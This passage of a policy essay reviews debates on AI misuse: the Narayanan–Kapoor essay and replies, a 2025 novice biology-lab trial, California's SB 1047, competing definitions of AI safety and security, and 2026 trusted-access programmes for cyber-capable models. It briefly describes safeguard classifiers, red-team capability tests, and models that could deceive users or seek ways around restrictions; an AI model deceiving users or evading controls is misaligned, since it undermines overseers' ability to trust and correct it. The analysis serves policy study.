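Their first recommendation was to put most defences against misuse outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses had been improving for about two decades, and they work on a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it. This part of the argument would hold even if nobody could trick a model into breaking its training, because a criminal can ask for an ordinary polite email and then use it for phishing.

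Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted developers and regulators to measure marginal risk separately for each kind of misuse. They expected open-weight models to be little more dangerous than closed ones in some fields and clearly more dangerous in others. But they saw one general advantage in keeping the weights private, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can review an account's past activity. An analyst who might learn nothing from a single request can examine hundreds together, sometimes after an attack has provided evidence of intent. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this far easier than teaching a model to judge each request as it arrives, though they admitted that nobody outside the companies had reliable evidence of how well such reviews worked.

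On this view, people can always misuse a model, so red teams should stop testing for that and instead find out what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders would then have time to prepare. For example, a red team might try to build a system that carries out a whole cyberattack, from choosing a victim to hiding the evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted outsiders to lead this work. A developer that finds its model giving dangerous answers can train it to stop, and so avoid bad publicity. If the same developer builds the best hacking system it can and the system works, it has no such remedy and must admit that it is knowingly selling a tool for attacks, so it is better off not finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor were also wary of some outsiders, because much of the evidence on biological risk had come from groups funded by a small number of effective-altruism organisations (effective altruism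 is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good).

The recommendation on red teaming brings the essay closer to its opponents than its title suggests. An early warning about what a model can do is a finding about that model, and the developer or a tester has to obtain it before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* had proposed much the same tests. After a bad result, however, Anderljung and colleagues would consider holding the model back, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen the defences.

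Narayanan and Kapoor still thought developers had responsibilities. They proposed that anyone who hosts a model, closed or open, should have to monitor and report misuse. They acknowledged that downstream defences place a burden on everybody else. For instance, everyone has to adjust to the fact that a realistic video no longer proves that something happened. They thought developers should morally bear some of this burden, since they take the profits, but knew of no legal tool that would make them.

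### What the replies add

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), who writes about AI and law, replied on 2 May in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with several of the essay's points but objected to its general rule. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the system around it or the setting where people use it. In his view, choosing the best place takes skill and depends on the case, so a blanket statement that excludes either option is unhelpful.

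Others have compared models with aircraft and medicines. Hijackers turned airliners into weapons in September 2001, and prescription painkillers fed the American opioid crisis, so neither product is safe in every context. Governments still regulate in detail how companies design and test both. Those rules deal mostly with ordinary use and some carelessness, so the comparison fits accidents better than the deliberate misuse that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But it has some force for misuse too. After 2001, airlines fitted reinforced, locked cockpit doors, which work without anyone having to identify the hijacker, because honest passengers have no reason to enter the cockpit. A safeguard in a model can work the same way if it blocks something that hardly any honest user wants.

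The essay moves between the claim that a model alone cannot guarantee safety and the claim that work on the model achieves little. The phishing example establishes the first, and O'Keefe's reply is compatible with it. Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that they don't consider work on the model useless, and their statement that fixing safety "at the model level alone" is unlikely to succeed supports only the first claim. But their advice to put defences *primarily* outside the model requires something like the second claim, which does not follow from the first. For example, refusals that stop half of all attackers don't guarantee safety, but they halve the expected harm if those attackers can't get the same help elsewhere.

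How much model-level work achieves is therefore an empirical question, and the answer varies by type of misuse. It depends on how easily a request's purpose can be inferred, what honest users lose when the model refuses, and whether a good defence exists outside the model. For phishing, all three factors favour relying on email scanners. Biology is harder to judge because the purpose of a request is easier to infer and nobody has an equivalent of the email scanner for a new virus. On biology, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on the claim that a model adds little to what a would-be attacker can already find.

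### Testing the biology example in a laboratory

When the essay appeared, the best-known evidence on that claim was an OpenAI study of whether language models helped people find information about biological threats. Narayanan and Kapoor praised it for comparing the model with the internet, but objected that a few hours of searching is a small part of making a weapon. They wanted to know whether AI helps with the rest.

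A trial in the summer of 2025 came closer to an answer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have internet access and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have internet access without language models. Both groups had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

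The tasks imitated *reverse genetics*, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants used a virus that is not known to cause disease and that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The first task was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, to assemble specified pieces of DNA, and to produce the virus in cells. A fifth task was to measure RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They received a goal and a list of the laboratory's stock, which included materials they didn't need, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

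The safety classifiers that the developers use to screen requests and answers were switched off, so the trial came closer to measuring what the models could contribute than what a member of the public would get from them.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily account for a difference of one person. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported that the lack of a clear effect surprised many experts. Forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without.

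So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and only a 73% chance if they had tripled the odds.

The results for single tasks look somewhat better for the language models. Of the participants with access to them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps. Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks. They estimate that access to language models makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore moderately reduce the chance of success or well over double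 it, though the estimated probability that it helps is about 85%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat the result as suggestive.

The transcripts help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave the wrong sequences and materials when asked which pieces of DNA to join. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

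Much of this supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Access to a model that does well on biology exams did not make novices noticeably better at the whole job, and the practical work was the obstacle, as they had said. But they had named growing cells without killing them as one of the hard parts, and more than half of the internet-only group managed it. It was also the task where the models' benefit was clearest. The trial left out some of the other obstacles they listed, since Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to make or spread a dangerous virus.

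The result also reflects the mid-2025 models that participants used, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

The trial also did not include trained biologists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask precise questions, while novices may lack the knowledge to do either. They think this may be why other studies found that AI speeded up the work of trained researchers. If trained people gain most, the claim that models add little in biology is weaker than it appears from the trial. But the argument about context becomes stronger, because a trained biologist with bad intentions asks much the same questions as any other biologist, so the developer would have to find out who is asking.

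### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a model-based rule, in California's legislature on 7 February 2024, about four weeks before the essay. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to a model made by training a covered one further, if the further training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would only rise with inflation. As computing became cheaper, a developer might have passed 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered the model.

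The bill covered only "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of comparable severity. The bill therefore applied to some cases with no malicious user.

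| Stage | What the developer would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against theft and misuse; be able to shut it down completely; write a safety protocol that includes tests for critical harm, and publish it with any necessary redactions |
| Before release, or use inside the company for anything beyond training and testing | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm; hold it back if the risk was unreasonable |
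| Afterwards | Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026; report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General |

The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules, and the bill protected employees who reported a serious risk.

The bill applied a version of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. The trial's internet-only group provides roughly the comparison that a court would have had to make. But the exclusion covered information, whereas Hong and colleagues measured help. Harm from a model that coached a novice using facts from public textbooks might have been excluded, even if the novice could never have succeeded with the textbooks alone.

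Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill because it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning, also supported it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared the bill to requiring companies to run clinical trials before selling a drug. Supporters called the bill light because it affected only developers who could spend $100 million on training one model.

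Jeremy Howard and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill. The AI researcher Andrew Ng preferred rules against particular abuses, such as deepfake pornography. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in a Fortune column that the bill would harm American innovation. The magazine noted that her own AI company had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024).

A dispute over the bill's wording closely follows the two claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Earlier drafts asked a developer for "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in August changed this to "reasonable care". Critics said that even the new wording required developers to be confident that nobody could use a model for a catastrophe, and that no developer can be confident of this. Supporters replied that reasonable care doesn't mean certainty,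 and that existing law already required it of AI developers. On the supporters' reading, the bill is compatible with the claim that a model alone cannot guarantee safety. It still depends on the belief that developers' testing and precautions can prevent a worthwhile share of the worst cases.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

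Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for his veto in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. The second was that it ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

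The point about size is a fair criticism of SB 1047's trigger. President Biden's executive order had partly addressed the problem by setting a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and SB 1047 had nothing similar. But the obvious remedy is a law that covers more models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe for a moment that Newsom had vetoed the bill for being too narrow.

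Newsom's emphasis on high-risk environments, critical decisions and sensitive data suggests a different kind of law, with rules for hospitals, banks and employers, much like the list of purposes in the EU's 2021 proposal. Such rules may be a good idea, but they would do little about the harms SB 1047 targeted. Someone making a biological weapon doesn't deploy an AI system in a regulated sector. He asks a general-purpose model questions, and each answer may look like one of the basic functions that Newsom wanted to leave alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted attention to context, but they meant what a particular user intends and which defences stand in the way, which a list of sensitive industries doesn't capture.

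The complaint about basic functions is also weaker than it sounds, because the bill's duties applied to the model as a whole. A developer would not have had to repeat the tests for each basic use, such as writing a recipe or making a spreadsheet.

Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said he had signed more than a dozen laws on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. He wanted any further law to be based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. For biological weapons, such evidence is slow to collect. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks of laboratory work and published their results six months after it ended. By then, they had to caution that newer biology systems made fewer errors than the models they had tested.

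## 2025: competing definitions of AI safety, and the turn to "security"

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both said they wanted AI to be safe, but they often meant different things. In 2025 several groups of researchers tried to define "AI safety", and the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of the institutes they had set up to test AI models.

### A definition based on what research is for

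In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the broadest definition. They hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This includes research on biased hiring software and privacy as well as on terrorism and systems that escape human control. They care where the field's boundary lies because it affects which projects get priority and which experts politicians listen to.

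Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many people in the field would accept this definition if asked, but often act on a narrower one. Sometimes people use "AI safety" only for catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the Wikipedia article on the subject began with accidents, misuse and other harms, then described the field as particularly concerned with existential risks. People also sometimes treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that looks for hazards in machines and other designed systems, estimates how likely they are and finds ways to reduce them. The two accept engineering methods but object to requiring them for all AI safety work, because that would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, and proposals to license the training of large models.

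Their method, *conceptual engineering*, is to ask which concept it would be best to have, even if people currently use the word differently. They want a concept of AI safety to explain what the field's central research has in common and to help reduce harm.

On the first purpose, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special link to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text its developer trained it on. Researchers who treat only the bomb instructions as a safety problem may miss this common cause.

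On the second, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. One chooses its projects and advisers only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Another considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only work that uses engineering methods. They expect the two restricted communities to prevent less harm, since each rules out some useful projects before looking at them.

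This comparison nearly assumes its conclusion. The unrestricted community does best because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it picks the best projects. Real researchers don't know in advance which those are, and a broad definition won't help them find out. Specialists in catastrophe might learn faster from one another, or might keep work on rare disasters from losing its funding to problems that are easier to measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer a similar worry by saying that work on catastrophes would still come first if it had the most merit, though they suspect it doesn't. Their point about common causes is stronger because it depends on how people actually do the research.

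### When a person chose the harm

It is not obvious what counts as a harm from an AI system when a person decided to do the harm. Three examples help to show how far the definition reaches. (It covers only research, so what matters in each case is the work behind the measure.)

Harding and Kirk-Giannini list large-scale terrorism that AI makes possible among the harms from AI. Under their definition, research on getting models to refuse to help with weapons is therefore AI safety research, even though the terrorist chose to kill. The AI system only has to contribute to the harm, and they don't say how much. A refusal may prevent nothing if the same instructions are in a library book, but the research still counts because the definition depends on its aim. Whether the research is worth funding depends on the marginal risk.

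Research behind a law against sexual deepfakes also counts as AI safety, and the law itself may too, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini include proposals for governing AI. The law might punish the person who publishes the image and place no requirements on the company that made the image generator. If it also covers fakes made by hand in photo-editing software, only part of its purpose concerns AI.

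A bank's fraud filter is the hardest case. Suppose the filter holds back unusual transfers. Fifteen years ago, improving it had nothing to do with AI safety, because the harm came from thieves who had no AI. Now some thieves clone a relative's voice to ask for money. The filter can stop the transfer without any information about the phone call. If the bank's engineers set out to stop fraud with cloned voices, their project is AI safety. If they set out to stop fraud in general, it arguably isn't, even if they write the same code and protect the same customers. (If the filter is itself an AI system and wrongly freezes honest people's accounts, work on reducing those mistakes counts too.)

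On this reading, restricting models, screening users, punishing uses and strengthening defences can all be AI safety. The definition determines who belongs to the field but not where they should act. It may even draw attention away from good measures, since some of the best protection against AI-assisted crime comes from people with no particular interest in AI. A narrower reading that counted only harm from a system's own behaviour would exclude the refusal and the deepfake law. It would also return the field to roughly its 2016 research agenda, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini clearly don't want.

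### What researchers had been publishing

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also opposed tying safety to existential catastrophe, but they argued from a review of published research. They searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of papers in two large academic databases for terms such as "machine learning" together with variants of "safe", "robust" and "align". The search, which closed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by looking for work related to 11 influential papers. After removing papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a motive, or applied only to one narrow field, they read the remaining 383, tagged them with keywords and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed.

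Their main finding is that peer-reviewed safety research covers a wide range of practical problems in current systems. The largest of their eight groups concerns noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples that make a program classify images badly. Others cover systems that nobody can monitor properly, systems that explore dangerously while learning, and attacks that trick a model. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this research as continuing older safety practice in fields such as aviation and medicine. They worry that a definition centred on existential risk excludes the people who do this work, and gives anyone who doubts that risk a reason to resist safety measures altogether.

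The review shows that there is a lot of this research, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the field that research makes up. Searching for "robust" naturally finds papers about noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge leaving out most preprints and the online forums where some communities discuss AI safety. Much of the writing about catastrophe appears in those sources. Their rule against narrow applications probably also removed much of the research on cars and hospitals. None of their eight groups is specifically about someone misusing a system that works as intended, so the review has little bearing on whether safety should cover misuse.

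### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers who certify cars and medical equipment complained instead that much of the new safety work ignored where people would use the system. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls safety *downstream* when someone assesses it in a particular setting, and *upstream* when a developer assesses a general-purpose model apart from any one use. Companies do upstream work when they test whether a model can help with weapons or evade human control.

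Their example is a humanoid robot, which needs different safety plans in a care home and a factory. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on how hard it can push and very reliable control software. In a factory the people most at risk are maintenance workers, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near.

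A downstream analysis starts from a hazard, such as a syringe pump giving the wrong dose. Engineers trace it back to possible faults, such as a sticking valve, and change the design so that no single fault can cause the hazard. They then write a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In many industries a regulator checks the safety case before anyone uses the system.

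Upstream tests can give an early warning that a model can help with a cyberattack, whoever uses it. They can also reveal general weaknesses, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data. They can't show whether a weakness will hurt anyone. McDermid and colleagues ask what happens when a self-driving car moves from France to Germany. The answer depends on whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look the same are also the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. They also note that in tests of frontier models, tens of per cent of attempts to get past safeguards succeed, while engineers of dangerous machinery may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours. How much this gap matters depends on the use. Failing in one case out of ten hardly matters for a program that recommends films, but would be intolerable for one that sets drug doses.

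Downstream analysis requires knowing a system's design and the setting where it will be used. McDermid and colleagues describe how hard it is to meet this requirement even for an electric car motor. One car might have a motor at each wheel and another a single motor on the back axle, so an engineer approving the motor by itself has to consider every arrangement. A language model has far more possible uses, users can alter it, and engineers still do most safety analysis by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context therefore supports downstream safety better for a robot or a drug pump than for a general-purpose chatbot.

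Each kind of work can supply something the other lacks. For example, a shipping regulator can't discover by studying ships whether two AI systems are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model planning a ship's route makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 voyages, and a second AI system that checks the route misses one in 1,000 such mistakes. If their errors are independent, a dangerous route gets through once in a million voyages. But if both systems come from the same underlying model, they may overlook the same rock, and the true figure could be close to one in 1,000. Engineers call this a *common mode failure*. McDermid and colleagues warn that even two different models are likely to share limitations if their developers used the same training data.

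They suggest dividing the work accordingly. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency would remain responsible for AI on ships, since it has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to look beyond shipping. A national AI regulator would advise the agency about the models. The regulator would also deal with uses that belong to no sector, such as influencing elections, and with failures across sectors, such as every transport booking system going wrong at once.

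### Accidents and attackers

Another proposal was to keep "safety" for accidents. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To guard against noise on the line, Alice adds a checksum, a number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs, he knows something has changed. The checksum doesn't protect them from an attacker, Eve, who can alter the text and calculate a new checksum to match. To guard against her, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

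If a tester sends an AI system a million ordinary requests and only one goes wrong, accidents are probably rare, but an attacker who finds that request can send it repeatedly. Lin and colleagues also point out that safety and security can conflict, because explaining how a system works helps its developers find faults but may help attackers too.

The division is much less clear for misuse, which Lin and colleagues place where safety and security overlap. They treat it as a safety matter when a patient relies on wrong medical advice, and as a security matter when an attacker tricks a chatbot into writing malware. But Narayanan and Kapoor's phisher, who asks only for an ordinary polite email, fits neither description. The chatbot worked as its developer intended, and the phisher didn't steal data or evade a filter. The only attack was on the person who received the email. The case counts as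 "unintended harm" only if the developer's intention is what matters, because the phisher intended the harm.

Safeguards are also hard to classify as safety or security. Lin and colleagues put content filters under safety and resistance to trickery under security. Under that division, a team that trains a model to refuse weapons requests would be doing safety work, but making the refusal hard to evade would be security work, even though the refusal was always meant to stop hostile people.

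Lin and colleagues count a system that pursues the wrong goal as a safety problem, because there is no human attacker. But if such a system searches for ways around its restrictions, it is more like Eve than like noise, and its developer may need the access controls and monitoring that security specialists use against intruders.

### Paris, London and Washington

Politicians were changing their vocabulary for other reasons. On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the theme of an earlier conference. He made four main points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025): American AI should remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship,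 and it should create jobs. None was about weapons or accidents. According to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he also said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated the speech as an attack on European regulation.

In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed that "security" should mean protection against threats that were impossible or impractical before AI, such as biological weapons in the hands of people without much scientific training, or cyberattacks that find new targets without human direction. He would leave bias and deepfakes mostly to existing law, with modest changes. He admitted that privacy is a borderline case, since AI can infer a pregnancy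 or an illness that someone never disclosed, and asking for consent to collect data doesn't prevent this.

Frazier's policies combine controls on dangerous capabilities with better defences for infrastructure and against disease. His test has a weakness, because a new threat is not necessarily larger than an old one. An old crime such as fraud can do enormous damage if AI makes it cheap to commit. It is also not always clear that a capability is new in practice, as the 2025 laboratory trial with novices showed for biology.

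The British government divided the issues differently. Three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed fraud, child sexual abuse, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons as concerns. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

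Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department dealt with bias, and that Britain must consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. Lin and colleagues would call addressing risks from the models themselves safety, so the institute's new name didn't match their distinction.

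The research institute AI Now (2025) objected to the closer partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory. It saw this as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' vulnerabilities could threaten national security. The government had described the partnership as a way to assess risks, which is different from using AI in defence. AI Now's warning would apply if the assessments led to military use.

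On 3 June, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, yet most of the tasks the department gave the centre concerned national security.

| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
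|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Bias | Outside the institute's focus | Not among the listed tasks |
| Harm from a model's own behaviour | Kyle's letter includes it | Named only for adversaries' systems, as covert malicious behaviour |
| Models to test | Open or closed, from any country | American and adversary systems |
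| Other work | Research on criminal misuse | Voluntary standards; opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation |

The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the missing word "safety". It is much easier for a tester to demonstrate that a model finds software flaws than that a future model would resist human control. If the centre reads the word strictly, it could put off work on resistance to human control until there has been an incident. But the list begins with "such as", so the centre could interpret it more broadly.

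In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries. MacKenzie is right about the testing, which continues within the same parent agency, but Carvao better describes the centre's new duties. If the centre's testers found a danger in an American model that justified a European rule, their evidence would count against the regulatory position the centre is supposed to defend abroad.

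The institutes' names are a poor guide to what they do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the American *safety* institute's 2024 description of its purpose: to advance the understanding and mitigation of the risks of advanced AI. By June 2026 the British AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, described its mission in almost the same terms. "Security" suggests a concern with attackers, but both governments still wanted their institutes to test models, which is upstream work. In the United States, testing depends on voluntary agreements, and the Commerce Department's statement gives the centre no power to block a release, so the developer still decides who gets the model.

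## 2026: giving the strongest models only to trusted users

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was general-purpose but exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing *exploits*, code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that such skills would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. It wanted those who maintain important software to find and repair the flaws first. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million worth of free use.

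This is an example of trusted access. OpenAI had started a similar cybersecurity programme in February with automated identity checks, and later added more tiers, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video program, for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times.

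Britain's AI Security Institute, which is separate from the company, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. The newer version may not be better, because with so few runs, two equally good versions could differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

Small improvements at each step can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step about 96% of the time would finish three runs in ten, and one that succeeded about 98% of the time would finish six. But these results come from a simulation, not a real company with staff watching for intruders, so they are better evidence of the model's skill than of how many real attacks would succeed.

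In an update to *Project Glasswing* on 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. They could find flaws faster than anyone could check, report and repair them. This limits what a head start can achieve, because unrepaired flaws will remain when attackers get an equally good model. Withholding GPT-2 in 2019 had delayed access by nine months at most. Anthropic was also counting on a delay, but this time defenders could use the model during the delay.

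On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

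### One model sold as two products

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

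The main difference between the two products is a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check requests and answers while someone is using Fable. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity safeguards.

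Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some requests that were probably harmless. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In biology and chemistry, Fable passed most requests to the weaker model. Narayanan and Kapoor had treated refusing the whole subject as an unreasonable sacrifice for safety, but Anthropic did something close to it. Users lost less than Narayanan and Kapoor had assumed, because a biologist still got an answer from a fairly capable model.

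If a model is its weights, Fable and Mythos are one model, and there is no single answer to whether it is safe. Anthropic considered the weights safe enough for the general public with the classifiers on, and for a small group of organisations with some of them off. For misuse, "safe" therefore describes a product and its customers, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had claimed. But the weights still matter, because testers had to measure what the model could do before anyone knew that it needed such strong classifiers, and because anyone who stole the weights could run them without classifiers.

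Accidents differ from misuse because checking who customers are does not stop a model from deceiving them. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving its users, and found a low level of it. It concluded that Fable's level would be similar because the underlying model was the same. In this case, Anthropic treated safety as a property of the weights.

### How someone becomes a trusted user

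On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its single level of cybersecurity access with three tiers and began moving Glasswing members into the highest. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
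| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also proof of security work, such as professional certificates or a record of reported flaws | Also authority to test such systems; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
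| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

Take a company that wants its own staff to test its network by attacking it. An administrator applies on behalf of the whole company and gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, the company also names the head of its testing team and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must attest that it does background checks and uses login methods that a fake website can't steal. (An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.)

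Once Anthropic approves the company, an administrator turns on access for selected employees. The model then blocks less of their work, although in every tier Anthropic still prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. The company may use the access only on its own systems unless it gets separate approval to work for clients. Anthropic normally keeps records of how people in the programme use the model, and staff review activity that automated systems flag as suspicious. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

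OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two main tiers, Blue and Red. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but OpenAI generally reserves Red for organisations. With Blue, some models refuse fewer requests for work such as analysing malware. The strongest general models keep their standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised cybersecurity model, requires a further approval. Approved users have to turn the access on before it affects a request.

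An individual can lose access to Daybreak without doing anything suspicious. OpenAI requires a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in, and can withdraw approval from someone who no longer has a suitable one registered. That person has to verify their identity again and reapply, and may be refused.

Strong logins and limits on the number of users make it harder for a criminal to use an honest customer's account, while identity checks are aimed at dishonest applicants. These checks don't reveal what an applicant intends, but they may deter a dishonest one, because the police can more easily find someone who has shown a passport. Professional certificates don't reveal intentions either, since a skilled criminal can pass an exam in breaking into computers. A history of reporting flaws to software makers is better evidence of good intentions.

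### Screening a million people, or a few thousand

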